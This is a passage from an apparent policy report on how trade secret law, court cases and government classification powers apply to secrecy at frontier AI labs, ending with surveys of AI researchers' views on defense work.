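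Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. In October the State Department sanctioned his business network, which consists of five Chinese entities according to Hess (2026), *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*. Sanctions don't require a jury verdict, so the government could still act against the companies after its espionage case failed.

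The Ding case shows that American courts will imprison someone who takes an AI company's documents to start a rival business. It is much weaker evidence of how they would treat someone who took algorithmic insights, because Ding mostly took documentation of computing infrastructure and prosecutors could point to the files. Even though he took files that could be found, he still had his job in December 2023, about nineteen months after he began taking them.

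### What an employee may take to a rival

Section 16600 of California's Business and Professions Code voids any contract that restrains a person from practicing a lawful profession, trade or business. It makes noncompetes unenforceable against ordinary employees, though someone who sells a business can still agree not to compete with the buyer. Since January 1, 2024, the ban has also covered agreements signed in other states, and workers can sue employers who violate it, according to the legal publisher Mondaq. Employers also had to tell staff that their existing noncompetes were void.

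In some other states, a company without a noncompete can try arguing "inevitable disclosure", meaning that someone who knows its secrets cannot help using them in a similar job, so a court should keep her out of that job. In *PepsiCo v. Redmond* (1995), a federal appeals court in Chicago accepted the argument and upheld an order that kept a former PepsiCo manager out of his new job at Quaker Oats for about five months.

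California's Court of Appeal rejected the doctrine of inevitable disclosure in *Whyte v. Schlage Lock* (2002). Whyte, a sales executive at the lock maker Schlage, left for a competitor, Kwikset. He had signed a confidentiality agreement but no noncompete. Schlage argued that he would inevitably use what he knew about its prices and plans. The court said an order on those grounds would give Schlage a noncompete Whyte had never agreed to. A trade secret owner in California has to show that a former employee has misappropriated a secret or is threatening to, and it is not enough that the employee remembers the secret and has taken a similar job.

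The Defend Trade Secrets Act contains a milder version of the same idea. A federal court cannot block someone from taking a new job. It may put conditions on the job, but only on evidence of threatened misappropriation and "not merely on the information the person knows". An injunction also cannot conflict with a state law that protects people's freedom to work, so section 16600 limits federal claims too.

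Employees also keep their general skill and experience, including what they gained at the old employer's expense. A researcher who has become good at diagnosing failing training runs can do the same for a competitor. No statute defines the line between such skill and a secret technique, so judges decide case by case, often after hearing experts who disagree.

A California appeals court applied this principle in Apple's favor in *Hooked Media Group v. Apple* (2020), after Apple had hired several employees of a start-up it had considered buying. The court held that suing a former employee merely for using their own knowledge in a new job would amount to "retroactively imposing on the employee a covenant not to compete". Another California court ruled the same year in *Brown v. TGS Management* that a confidentiality agreement can be void if it is so broad that it keeps someone out of their field.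 A lab therefore cannot avoid the ban on noncompetes by declaring everything a researcher learns confidential.

### xAI's two lawsuits

In August 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued Xuechen Li, one of its first engineers. It alleged that he had taken trade secrets about its Grok models to bring to OpenAI, and that he quit three days after selling about $7 million of company shares. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Researcher Stole Trade Secrets to Take To OpenAI, Suit Says* (2025) reports that xAI also said Li had admitted the theft in writing with a criminal lawyer present. If xAI's account is right, Li left just after his shares stopped being a reason to stay, as one would expect if pay is what secures researchers' cooperation with corporate secrecy, though one disputed case is weak evidence for a general claim.

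On September 2, Judge Rita Lin temporarily barred Li from any role at OpenAI involving generative AI, as Reuters' *Musk's xAI wins early order blocking engineer from sharing tech with OpenAI* (2025) reported. Li's lawyer had conceded that she would issue an order. According to Bloomberg Law's *Accused X.AI Code Thief Faces Civil Order, Criminal Probe* (2025), the lawyer was concerned that complying with parts of it might force Li to incriminate himself in a possible criminal case.

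The order technically allowed Li to work for OpenAI. But OpenAI's main business is generative AI, so few research jobs there would have remained open to him, and the company has since said that he never worked there. A court with evidence that a researcher took files can therefore come close to blocking a job, at least for a while, without breaking the rule against doing so.

xAI had much less success against OpenAI itself. It sued in September 2025, claiming that OpenAI had hired its staff and encouraged them to bring secrets along. Lin dismissed the case on February 24, 2026, because xAI "does not point to any misconduct by OpenAI", only to eight employees who had left for OpenAI at around the same time, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code* (2026). xAI asked for a six-month pause to look for evidence. She refused, on the ground that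 a company should investigate before it sues, as Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Denied Pause to Investigate in Tossed Suit Against OpenAI* (2026) reported.

xAI's amended complaint concentrated on a presentation that Li gave while OpenAI was recruiting him. xAI alleged that in it he disclosed how the company had trained Grok 4, in particular its methods for reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding good results) and for refining a model after its initial training. It said OpenAI wanted the information because it was "lagging" in these areas, according to International Business Times UK's *Elon Musk Suffers Second Court Blow In A Month*. On June 15, 2026, Lin dismissed the case again, in an *Order Granting Motion to Dismiss Without Leave to Amend*, so xAI could not file another version.

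Part of the problem was whether OpenAI knew it was receiving a trade secret. xAI relied on Li having shown or read out a slide marked "confidential". That would put OpenAI on notice only if its engineers understood that the word referred to xAI's information and that the information was a trade secret. But "confidential" could also have referred to Li's promise to keep the recruitment process private, or to material that was merely sensitive. When the alleged facts fit an innocent explanation equally well, a plaintiff must also plead facts that tend to rule it out, and Mondaq notes that xAI pleaded none. Lin also thought it routine for an employer to ask candidates about past work, and worried that a ruling for xAI could make any such question a legal risk.

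Lin's other reason may matter more for AI labs. Even if Li did reveal trade secrets, xAI alleged only that OpenAI had received them, which is neither disclosure nor use. Lin also held that a company wrongfully acquires a secret only through active conduct, such as asking for it or arranging to get it. She followed earlier California reasoning that nobody "acquires" a thing by accident, and that treating passive receipt as acquisition would come close to punishing mere possession. A candidate who volunteers a secret can be liable for disclosing it without making the people who happen to hear it liable.

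A lab is still not free to use everything candidates tell it. If its engineers recognize something as another company's secret and build it into a model, that is misappropriation. But the old employer would have to find out. An insight that a researcher can explain in ten minutes could pass between labs in an interview, with little legal risk to the lab that hears it as long as nobody asked for it and nobody can show what the lab did with it.

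Lin's ruling is a trial court decision, so it does not bind other judges. A higher court may also disagree with it, since xAI gave notice on July 13 that it would appeal (Blumberg, *OpenAI's feud with Musk's xAI carries on*). On the same day, OpenAI asked for just over $1 million in legal fees, arguing that xAI had sued in bad faith. The court refused on September 30 because xAI's claims, though inadequate, were not "objectively specious" (without any reasonable basis) (Konnath, 2026, *OpenAI Loses $1M Fee Award After Defeating SpaceXAI Suit*).

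Other companies have won early court orders in disputes over hiring. In April 2026 a federal judge in California barred the defendants in a dispute between two AI data companies from using, disclosing or destroying information they had allegedly obtained while interviewing, and then hiring, the plaintiff's employee (Mealey's, *Preliminary Injunction Granted In Trade Secrets Case Between 2 AI Data Platforms*, 2026).

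### Apple's case against OpenAI

Apple sued OpenAI, its hardware subsidiary io Products and two former Apple employees on July 10, 2026, less than a month after xAI's defeat. The two employees are Tang Tan, OpenAI's chief hardware officer, and Chang Liu, an engineer. Apple alleges that OpenAI asked for and took its trade secrets, whereas xAI had described OpenAI as listening. According to Apple, Liu got into its network after leaving and downloaded dozens of confidential files while working for OpenAI. Apple also alleges that Tan asked candidates to bring parts and prototypes to interviews, and that OpenAI had a supplier use a metal-finishing technique belonging to Apple.

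OpenAI denies wrongdoing and asked the court in August to dismiss the case. It said that Tan had followed normal recruiting practice and that Liu had been trying to help a former colleague, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Seeks Dismissal of Apple Trade Secrets Lawsuit* (2026).

Judge Edward Davila ordered OpenAI to hand over documents from its interviews with former Apple staff but refused Apple fast access to OpenAI's hardware research, Infobae's *Un juez ordenó a OpenAI entregarle a Apple sus registros de contratación* (2026) reported. At a hearing on October 14, he said he was "highly likely" to issue an injunction, and OpenAI agreed not to use the disputed information while the case continues and to collect copies of the data on 14 employees' devices. The judge can enforce this agreement, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI vows not to use trade secrets allegedly taken from Apple*,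 but it is not an admission.

On November 27 OpenAI filed counterclaims accusing Apple of stealing its trade secrets. It says an employee who returned to Apple after six months at OpenAI moved more than a hundred confidential files to personal accounts and presented OpenAI's product plans to Apple executives. Apple denies obtaining confidential information this way. OpenAI is also challenging Apple's confidentiality agreements as too broad, and a rule that bars former employees from recruiting old colleagues for a year. A trial is due to start on July 19, 2027, and neither side has proven its allegations (*Apple vs OpenAI*, 2026).

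The case concerns consumer devices, whose secrets include physical parts and factory processes, so it offers only indirect evidence about AI research. About 400 former Apple employees work at OpenAI, and Apple's lawyer told the judge that there were only "a few bad apples" among them. Apple had every reason to find wrongdoing, but it did not accuse most of the people who had left. Those it did not accuse may have kept Apple's secrets or passed on remembered know-how that Apple cannot detect.

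### A recording device at OpenAI

On September 30, 2026, OpenAI found a hidden audio recorder in an executive conference room at its San Francisco offices. Executives used the room to discuss research, product plans and commercial partnerships. FBI agents arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer at the company, on October 9, and OpenAI fired him. OpenAI said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data, according to The Korea Times' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room*.

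The National's *Saudi man suspected of spying on OpenAI released on bond* (2026) reports that prosecutors charged Alfozan with intercepting oral communications, which carries up to five years in prison and a $250,000 fine. He has pleaded not guilty. To prove this charge, prosecutors do not need to show that anybody in the room mentioned a trade secret, or that a company or government stood to benefit. The attorney general spoke publicly of intellectual property theft and a serious threat to national security, but a jury would not have to decide either.

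The evidence on those wider claims remains unclear. Prosecutors told the court in November that they knew of no evidence that Alfozan had spied, stolen trade secrets or worked for a foreign government. At a bail hearing on November 24, they said investigators had recovered 540 recordings from one of his devices, dozens of them allegedly of OpenAI meetings, and had found trade secret material on his computer. Judge Alex Tse released him on a $1 million bond, saying there was "no spy story" at that point, according to Hindustan Times' *‘No spy story’*. The trial is set for January 20, 2027, though the defense plans to seek a delay.

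Whatever the jury decides about Alfozan, the charge covers a kind of theft that fits awkwardly under trade secret law. Conversations can reveal a technique without anybody copying a document, which worried the specialists in the RAND study. Interception law protects the conversation itself, but only against outsiders who listen in, not against a colleague who takes part in the meeting and repeats it elsewhere.

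### A worked example

A hypothetical researcher named Ruth leaves one San Francisco lab for another. She signed a confidentiality agreement but, like other employees in California, has no enforceable noncompete.

**She takes files.** Suppose Ruth copies training code and experiment logs before leaving, to use in her new job. She has broken her agreement, and a court will probably find that she acquired trade secrets by improper means even if she never opens the files again. The old lab can ask for the files back, damages and an order keeping her off related projects. Prosecutors could charge her under section 1832 if they can prove that she meant to benefit someone other than the old lab and knew that the old lab would suffer. Section 1831 would apply only if she meant to help a foreign government or knew that she would. The new lab is at risk if its managers asked for the files or knowingly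 used them, but it has a good defense if she kept them at home and told nobody.

Suppose instead that Ruth takes no files but remembers an unpublished recipe for mixing training data, which her old team spent a year finding. The recipe can still be a trade secret. The old lab cannot keep her from taking the new job merely because she knows it, but if she uses it or explains it to her new colleagues, she has misappropriated it. She would reply that the recipe was part of her general skill, and that defense is stronger the more the recipe resembles ordinary good judgment about data.

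The old lab's main difficulty would be finding out whether Ruth had shared its secret. It cannot inspect a rival's training runs on suspicion alone, and if the new lab's models improve, the new lab can say that its own researchers found the recipe. A criminal case is possible in theory, because the statute also covers passing on a secret without permission, but without files, prosecutors would have to prove beyond reasonable doubt what Ruth said and what she intended.

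Ruth also knows that her old lab spent three months and a lot of computing power on an approach that did not work. This knowledge can be a trade secret too. Most state laws and the federal definition are modeled on the Uniform Trade Secrets Act, whose official commentary specifically includes the results of lengthy and expensive research showing that a process will not work. If Ruth tells her new team not to bother with the approach because her old lab has tried it, she has disclosed a secret.

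But she can use the same knowledge silently, by never proposing the failed approach. That leaves no code, document or product for an expert to examine. A court could hardly order her to repeat the failure at her new employer's expense, and an order keeping her away from the whole subject would look much like a noncompete. In practice, the law can be enforced against Ruth over what she knows about failures only if she talks about them and someone reports it.

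### Which breaches reach a court

The cases above are a heavily filtered sample. A breach appears in court records only if the company detects it, has enough evidence to make a claim, and decides that suing is worthwhile. Each condition is easier to meet when someone copied files, because computers log copying and a judge can order a search of a laptop but not of a researcher's memory. The shortage of cases about remembered techniques is therefore poor evidence that researchers keep those techniques secret.

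Even a company that knows someone took its files may be unable to prove what a rival did with them. Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation* raises the question of how xAI, had its case survived, could have shown that a particular stolen file or method had shaped OpenAI's models. Anyone who opens a phone can see a copied part, but a training technique affects billions of learned numbers, none of which is labeled with its source.

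Cost keeps other disputes out of court. OpenAI sought $1 million from xAI and said this was only part of what it had spent on a case that never reached trial. A lawsuit can also draw attention to the secret, annoy staff the company wants to keep and invite counterclaims, as Apple has found. A lab that hires freely from its competitors may hesitate to ask a judge for rules that would apply to its own recruiting. Many disputes that do reach court are settled. Waymo and Uber settled their case over self-driving technology in February 2018, days into the trial, so the jury never decided whether Uber had used Waymo's secrets.

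Court records can also make theft look more common than it is. Companies filed 1,552 federal trade secret cases in 2025, about 20 percent more than in 2024, according to figures quoted by Mondaq. These cases cover every industry, and the rise may reflect a greater willingness to sue as much as more theft. Where noncompetes are void, a trade secret suit is one of the few ways a company can penalize a departure. OpenAI accuses both Musk and Apple of suing for strategic reasons, though any defendant has an incentive to say this.

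None of this makes it possible to estimate how often AI researchers break their agreements, but the legal risks help explain why they might keep them. A researcher who takes files faces a real chance of discovery, a ruined career and perhaps prison, so leaving them behind is little evidence that she supports the secrecy. She runs a much smaller legal risk if she carries a technique in her head to a rival. If she still keeps it to herself, fear of a lawsuit can explain only part of her silence, and the rest must come from loyalty, professional habit, worry about misuse or a sense of obligation.

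Classification would close some of the legal gaps. Prosecutors would not have to prove that the information had commercial value, and for some offenses they would not have to prove that the disclosure was intended to benefit a foreign government. Classification would not help them discover what a researcher told a colleague in conversation.

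## Statutes and precedents: how far the government can classify private AI research

The government has no power to classify most private AI research, so classification cannot make up for the weaknesses of trade secret law there. American law lets officials make some private work secret, but each power depends on a specific condition: government ownership, nuclear subject matter, a patent application, a foreign recipient or a signed contract. A training method that a lab develops with its own money and keeps to itself falls outside nearly all of these powers.

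### What the executive order covers

The Obama administration's order lets officials classify information only if the government owns, controls or produced it, but it does not define "control". Officials might claim to control whatever a lab gives them for testing, but seeing a technique does not obviously entitle an agency to decide what the lab does with its own copy.

The order also says that officials may not classify basic scientific research that is "not clearly related to the national security", and that they should not classify anything if they significantly doubt the need. The ownership condition protects a frontier lab far more than these limits, which would probably help little because an official could easily connect a powerful training method to national security.

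That protection weakens once a lab works for the government. A technique developed under a defense contract counts as produced for the government, even if the same engineers built the underlying commercial model on their own. Contractors and grantees who create something they think needs classifying must protect it and send it to the relevant agency, which has 30 days to decide. Agencies can also classify their own findings. If government testers discover that a commercial model can help with cyberattacks, they can keep the test results secret even if they have no power over the model.

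### Restricted Data and private inventors

The Atomic Energy Act applies to private work. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018) defines Restricted Data as all data, except what the government has declassified, on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons; the production of special nuclear material, such as plutonium and enriched uranium; and the use of that material to produce energy. *DOE Classifies Privately Held Info* (2001), from the Federation of American Scientists newsletter Secrecy News, gives the example of a citizen who sketches a bomb design on a napkin, which the government could in theory claim.

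Classification is less automatic than the phrase "born secret" suggests. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, officials presume new information within the definition is classified until the Energy Department's director of classification reviews it. The director can confirm the classification only if release could reasonably be expected to cause "undue risk to the common defense and security". The director also considers whether experts already know the information, whether it would help an adversary or terrorist build a weapon, and whether the public would benefit from it. If private people produced the information without a government contract, the secretary or deputy secretary of energy must decide personally and in writing, then announce the decision publicly without revealing the details.

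The main limit on applying the Act to AI is its subject matter. A general method of training models is not data about atomic weapons, even if someone could use the resulting model to help design one, so officials cannot bring AI under the Act simply by arguing that it is as dangerous as a bomb. Mathematics, engineering and other basic science are also presumed unclassified under the rules.

### The SILEX precedent

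The best-documented case of the government classifying a private invention concerns uranium enrichment, which raises the proportion of the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Enriched uranium can fuel a power station or, if enriched much further, a bomb. In 1992, the Australian company Silex Systems began developing a way to enrich uranium with lasers, and in 1996 the American company USEC bought rights to develop it. In June 2001, the Department of Energy classified parts of the process as privately generated Restricted Data in its *Record of Decision To Classify Certain Elements of the SILEX Process*.

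Laser Focus World's *Laser Isotope Separation* repeats a claim by Greenpeace that SILEX was the first privately held technology in history to receive this classification. The claim is probably wrong. Secrecy News reported in 2001 only that it was the first time in over twenty years. The newsletter later called SILEX the only known case, but withdrew that statement after hearing from two officials. Andrew Weston-Dawkes, who ran the Energy Department's classification office, knew of at least one other case, involving a different laser method of separating isotopes. Bryan Siebert, who had run the office before, recalled that in the early 1970s the government had considered some of the laser fusion technology at KMS Fusion, a private company, to be classified.

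Both men were speaking from memory, but a document from the period makes their accounts more plausible. In 1972 the Atomic Energy Commission told anyone working on isotope separation to notify it once a process had been demonstrated, so it could advise them on classification. SILEX was the first case announced under a 1998 rule that requires public notice, which may be why it looked like the first case ever.

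SILEX's owners did not contest the decision and had good reasons to cooperate. They needed government approval to build a plant, and the United States and Australia had signed an agreement in May 2000 to help bring the technology to market. USEC had been a government corporation until 1998. After classification, the commercial project continued under both countries' security rules, according to Newsfile's *SILEX Uranium Enrichment Technology*. FAS reports that American regulators later licensed General Electric-Hitachi to build an enrichment plant in North Carolina using the process.

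An AI lab sells to the general public and has competitors who publish, so it would have much more reason to fight a classification order than SILEX's owner did. SILEX is a good precedent for classifying a private invention when a statute already covers the field and the owner is willing, but it offers little evidence of what would happen if the owner sued.

### When a model might be "born secret"

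The Atomic Energy Act could still apply to an AI model that has learned how to design nuclear weapons. Zhang and Henderson's Princeton University analysis, *AI “Born Secret”?*, distinguishes between models whose weights anyone can download and models available only through a company's servers.

If downloadable weights contain nuclear weapons information that users can extract, the weights might be Restricted Data from the moment the model learned it. A company that keeps its weights private can filter the model's answers, so perhaps only an answer that reveals weapons information would be Restricted Data. Downloadable weights also pose a practical problem, because nobody can recall them once thousands of people have copied them.

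Showing that its model had learned everything from public sources would not help a company. In 1979, the government sued to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. Howard Morland had written it from interviews and public material. The government argued that the danger lay in combining concepts that nobody had previously disclosed together, and a judge blocked publication. A language model that draws on millions of documents might well make similar combinations.

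The Atomic Energy Act punishes people who communicate Restricted Data if they intend to injure the United States or have reason to believe that someone will use the data to do so. Zhang and Henderson suggest that a company's own warnings about its models' nuclear risks could help prosecutors show that the company had reason to expect such harm. That could discourage companies from publishing candid safety assessments. Zhang and Henderson also note that the attorney general can ask a court to stop a disclosure in advance, which could in principle block the release of a model.

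Zhang and Henderson think there is a high chance that a model's developer would be liable for such an answer. That seems too confident, since their main precedent is a preliminary order in a case that never reached a final judgment. If they are right, though, a lab might have to bar much of its staff from its own weights, because people need clearances to handle Restricted Data. Its training methods would remain unclassified, and it could try to avoid the problem by removing weapons-related material from the training data.

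### Secrecy through the patent office

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 applies when an inventor asks for a patent. The patent office shows sensitive applications to defense agencies. If an agency concludes that disclosure would harm national security, the office must order the inventor to keep the invention secret and must withhold the patent. The order can cover an invention that the government had no part in.

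An order lasts up to a year, or longer in wartime, and the office can renew it for as long as the agency says the national interest requires. The inventor can appeal to the secretary of commerce. Anyone who knowingly discloses the invention in breach of the order risks up to two years in prison and may lose the right to a patent.

Unlike the executive order, the Act offers inventors compensation for the damage that secrecy causes and for any government use of the invention. If the inventor and the agency cannot agree, the agency may pay up to 75 percent of what it considers fair, and the inventor can sue for more. Economists have used the Act's secrecy orders to measure how secrecy affects later invention.

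A lab can avoid the Invention Secrecy Act by not applying for a patent, which limits the Act's use for controlling AI. Patents normally require an inventor to publish the method, so labs are least likely to patent the algorithmic insights they most want to hide. If they keep those insights as trade secrets instead, the government cannot use the Act to order them to keep quiet.

### Deemed exports

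Export controls limit who may receive a technology but do not make it secret from Americans. The law treats the release of controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export to that person's country, known as a deemed export. An engineer could make one by explaining a controlled technique to a foreign colleague in the same office. The employer needs a license if sending the technology to the colleague's country would require one. Permanent residents, refugees and people granted asylum do not count as foreign nationals under this rule.

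The rule matters only if the Commerce Department controls the technology or has restricted a particular user or use. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued export controls on the weights of the most powerful closed models, but in May the Trump administration said it would rescind those controls and not enforce them. Officials can also tell a single company by letter that it needs a license, and Anthropic received an export letter in June 2026.

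Export controls exempt published information and fundamental research that scientists intend to publish, provided they have not accepted restrictions on that research for commercial or security reasons. A university group preparing a paper on a new technique would normally qualify. A company that discovers the same technique would not qualify if it kept the technique secret, which would expose its research to the controls.

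These controls affect foreign staff most. Export law would still allow an American researcher to discuss a controlled technique with Americans at a rival lab, but a colleague on a work visa might have to leave the project until a license arrived.

### Labs that accept classified contracts

A company that wants classified work has to join the National Industrial Security Program, the government's security system for contractors. It needs a facility clearance, for which the government vets its senior managers and checks whether foreign owners could influence it. It must also watch for insider threats and report security problems.

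These rules cover the classified work and the people and places involved in it, so a lab can assign the work to a separate team without restricting the rest of the company. They bind the company because it agreed to them. The government can therefore make more AI research secret by funding that research, without a new statute, as long as labs want the contracts and enough of their staff are willing and able to do the work.

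### The First Amendment problem

The government would face a constitutional obstacle if it tried to classify the work of researchers who had made no such agreement. American courts presume that prior restraints, which are orders that forbid speech before it happens, are unconstitutional. Mark and Scher (2025) argue in *Governing AI R&D* that enforcing a classification scheme for AI research could produce such an order. They support classifying dangerous research, so they have no obvious reason to exaggerate the difficulty.

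The argument starts with whether AI research is speech. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein challenged rules that required him to get a license before publishing an encryption program he had written. The courts that heard his case treated human-readable source code as expression, but did not extend this to the machine-readable version of the program. The rulings do not bind other courts.

Mark and Scher infer that algorithms are probably protected as speech, because researchers write them, read them and argue about them. They think weights are probably not, because weights are numerical instructions for a machine and nobody uses them to express ideas to another person. Academic research would have the strongest protection, and company research might have somewhat less.

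Classifying research does not by itself bar a publisher from printing it. The Pentagon Papers, a secret official history of the Vietnam War, were already classified when *The New York Times* obtained them in 1971, and the Supreme Court still refused to stop publication. According to Mark and Scher, the test from that case is whether publication will surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage. But that phrase comes from Justice Potter Stewart's concurring opinion. In its short opinion, the Court held only that the government had not met its heavy burden of justifying a restraint on publication.

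In *The Progressive*, the government won a rare order against publication. A few months later, a newspaper printed similar information, and the government dropped its case before a higher court could rule. As a result, no appeals court has decided whether the "born secret" rule is constitutional.

Mark and Scher doubt that AI research would meet the same standard. The government could cite the destruction caused by atomic bombs, but in September 2025 it could not cite comparable destruction by AI. Even with such evidence, officials would have to connect it to a particular disclosure. A judge might well accept that advanced AI is dangerous but not that a paper on mixing training data would cause irreparable harm.

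Officials could prosecute after someone publishes, but Mark and Scher say that officials often prefer to discipline leakers quietly because a trial may expose more secrets. Researchers who have signed an agreement with the government are in a much weaker position, as the *Snepp* case showed.

### Why Congress would have to act

Mark and Scher conclude that no agency currently has the authority to classify private AI research in general. Under the major questions doctrine, which the Supreme Court relied on in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), an agency needs clear permission from Congress before it decides a matter of great economic or political importance. Control over AI research would almost certainly count as such a matter.

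The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets presidents put government orders ahead of private ones, allocate scarce materials and demand information from companies. The Biden administration relied on it in its 2023 executive order on AI, which the Trump administration later revoked. Mark and Scher think the Act would be a poor basis for classification, because Congress wrote it to secure supplies for national defense, not to stop people from sharing what they know. They allow that emergency powers might support restrictions in a true emergency.

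A new statute would also have to let officials act quickly. Mark and Scher calculate that ordinary rulemaking can include up to 90 days of White House review, 30 to 60 days or more of public comment, then up to 90 more days of review. By then a technique may have lost much of its value. Exceptions for military matters or emergencies could shorten the process, but they would remove some of the public scrutiny that might make researchers more willing to accept the rules.

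### What classification would mean for a lab employee

Suppose Congress passed such a law and officials classified the training method developed by Dana, the hypothetical researcher from the discussion of consent. To keep working on it, she would need a clearance, which would mean filling in a long questionnaire about her past jobs, finances, foreign contacts and drug use. Investigators would check her answers and might interview her friends and relatives, and some positions would require a polygraph test.

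LawAI, a legal research organization, estimated after the federal staff cuts of 2025 that a Secret clearance typically takes several months. A Top Secret clearance with access to specially protected intelligence can take from six months to over a year. In May 2025, AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* gave a looser estimate of months or even years. Interim clearances can shorten the wait. Without one, Dana's method could lose its value before she gets permission to use it. LawAI also warns that the clearance standards on past drug use may exclude or discourage some specialists, especially in Silicon Valley.

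The citizenship requirement for security clearances would shut out many researchers at AI labs. The government occasionally gives non-citizens with rare skills limited access to classified information, but not to Top Secret material. A permanent resident who needs no license under the deemed export rules could still lose her place on a project if it were classified.

There is no good public count of how many frontier lab researchers were born abroad. AI Frontiers cites a figure from the think tank MacroPolo that nearly half of the world's top-tier AI researchers came from China. The data are from 2022 and treat the country of a researcher's first degree as their country of origin. According to MacroPolo, 38 percent of top-tier researchers working at American institutions came from China and 37 percent from the United States. Some of the foreign graduates have since become citizens, though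 some have relatives abroad who would still complicate their vetting. Even so, a citizens-only rule would probably exclude a large part of any frontier lab's research staff.

Once cleared, Dana would have to report foreign travel and many foreign contacts, often in advance. She would need approval before publishing anything that might touch on the classified method. She could challenge a classification under the Obama administration's order, but not for documents she had to submit for review before publication. If the new law copied the nuclear rules in the Code of Federal Regulations, she could not confirm or correct a public paper that described her method. A scientist might find this the hardest rule to accept, because she would have to stay silent while a rival published the same idea.

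The government would keep checking Dana's criminal and financial records while she held her clearance, and her workplace could monitor her closely. After Edward Snowden's leaks in 2013, the National Security Agency began watching staff for unusual behavior and requiring two people to approve sensitive actions, according to AI Frontiers. The routine checks would normally end when Dana left, but she would still have to keep the secrets she had learned. If she had had access to specially protected intelligence, she would also have to keep submitting relevant writing for review.

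The number of people subject to these rules would depend on what officials classified. Sella Nevo, who led a RAND study on protecting model weights, told AI Frontiers that the strictest security measures need only apply to the small groups who work directly with the weights of frontier models. Rules covering algorithmic insights would probably apply to most of the research staff.

### What officials could classify today

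The table sets out how the existing powers apply to different parts of a lab's work.

| Part of a lab's work | Could the government make it secret now? |
|---|---|
| Research under a classified contract | Yes, under the executive order and the contract |
| An agency's own tests of a lab's model | Yes, but this does not make the model secret |
| Weights or answers that reveal nuclear weapons design | Probably, under the Atomic Energy Act, though no court has applied it to a model |
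| A technique in a patent application | Yes, with yearly renewal and a right to seek compensation |
| Other privately developed weights | No, though export controls can limit who receives them |
| An unpublished technique the lab keeps as a trade secret | No, though export controls can limit sharing it with foreign nationals |
| A technique already published | No, unless it is Restricted Data, and secrecy would then achieve little |

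The government would therefore need a new statute to classify most of what frontier labs value, and it might have to compensate them. The Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that a trade secret can be property, and the Constitution requires compensation when the government takes property. It is unclear whether classification would count as a taking, especially if the lab could keep using the technique with cleared staff.

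Congress could restrict weights more easily than techniques. If Mark and Scher are right, weights have little or no protection as speech. Even if courts disagreed, a licensing system with clear standards, prompt decisions and court review could probably survive a constitutional challenge. A law against sharing techniques would face the strongest constitutional objections, so the government would still depend mainly on people who had agreed to keep them secret.

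## Surveys and open letters: what AI researchers say about government work

No published survey appears to have asked staff at frontier labs whether they would accept government classification of their own research. The closest evidence comes from surveys about working for the Pentagon and open letters about military contracts. This evidence is indirect, because a researcher might refuse to work on weapons but accept official secrecy, or willingly take a Pentagon grant but only if she could publish. The surveys also date from 2019 to 2021, before OpenAI stopped describing how it built its best models.

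### The 2020 survey of AI professionals

Between March and May 2020, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research group at Georgetown University, emailed about 4,000 people with AI skills at companies in six American metropolitan areas. Aiken, Kagan and Page (2020), in *“Cool Projects” or “Expanding the Efficiency of the Murderous American War Machine?”*, reported 160 responses, a 4 percent response rate. CSET found people through the skills listed on their LinkedIn profiles, so the sample probably includes many engineers and data analysts who would never train a frontier model.

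The main question was whether people generally felt negative, neutral or positive about working on an AI project funded by the Department of Defense. Of the 140 who answered, 38 percent were positive, nearly 40 percent were neutral and under a quarter were negative. CSET noted in an article on the results that only 7 percent felt extremely negative.

These figures count against the popular view that the tech industry refuses to work with the military, but they are imprecise. Even a random sample of 140 would have a margin of error of about eight percentage points around the 38 percent. A larger worry is that 96 percent of the people invited did not reply. Aiken and colleagues tried an invitation that did not mention defense, and the response rate barely changed, which suggests that the topic did not deter people from replying. They still could not rule out that the people who did not reply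 held different views.

They also ran an experiment in which each person read one of five descriptions of a contract their employer might bid for, then said how willing they would be to work on it. Two versions involved predicting extreme weather for disaster relief, two involved augmented-reality headsets for soldiers, and one involved back-office administration. Eighteen of the 21 people who read about American disaster relief were willing, compared with 8 of the 19 who read about headsets for American troops. The groups were too small to give precise percentages, but the average gap between relief and headset projects was statistically significant. Bringing in American allies made no significant difference.

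Survey respondents chose from a list of nine changes that might make them more willing to do Pentagon work. They most often chose the ability to provide a global benefit, such as humanitarian relief. A majority also chose funding for basic research only. Fewer chose looser limits on publication. Among respondents who disliked Pentagon work, 45 percent said non-combat projects would make them more willing, but only 9 percent said the same of a growing foreign threat. Among those who liked Pentagon work, 40 percent chose the foreign threat. A government that justified secrecy by pointing to foreign rivals might therefore persuade mostly people who already liked Pentagon work.

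Seventy-five people rated how much they trusted various organizations to develop AI in the public interest. More than three quarters trusted their own employer at least a fair amount, and equally many trusted academia that much. Only a minority had that much trust in the US government or the US military.

Researchers' high rating of their own employers may not show that they find corporate rules more legitimate, because only a minority trusted American tech companies in general. People who distrust an employer tend to leave it or never join, so the rating may reveal little about companies as a class. Researchers can also trust a company to develop AI well without thinking it has a right to their silence. Nearly all of the 62 people who answered a further question thought national governments should be responsible for limiting the harm done by new AI technology, and they tended to give governments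 more of that responsibility than companies.

### The one question that mentioned classification

Aiken and colleagues also asked which downsides of Pentagon work people found personally compelling. Among the 76 people who answered, the most common choice was discomfort with how the Pentagon might use the work. Other frequent choices included "security clearance and classification requirements", paperwork, scarce resources and limits on publishing.

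Only one of the 17 people who felt negative about Pentagon work chose the clearance option. People who felt positive, and so might take the work, chose it significantly more often because they saw clearances as a real drawback. The opponents in this small group were evidently not thinking about secrecy rules, but they might still object to such rules elsewhere, since people who would never take a job have little reason to worry about its entry requirements.

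The option also combines two complaints, because a person may resent a long background check but not mind keeping the secret afterwards, or the reverse. In more specific written comments, one person wanted projects without clearance requirements, another wanted international researchers to have access, and a third worried that secrecy would limit the choice of collaborators.

### Researchers who publish

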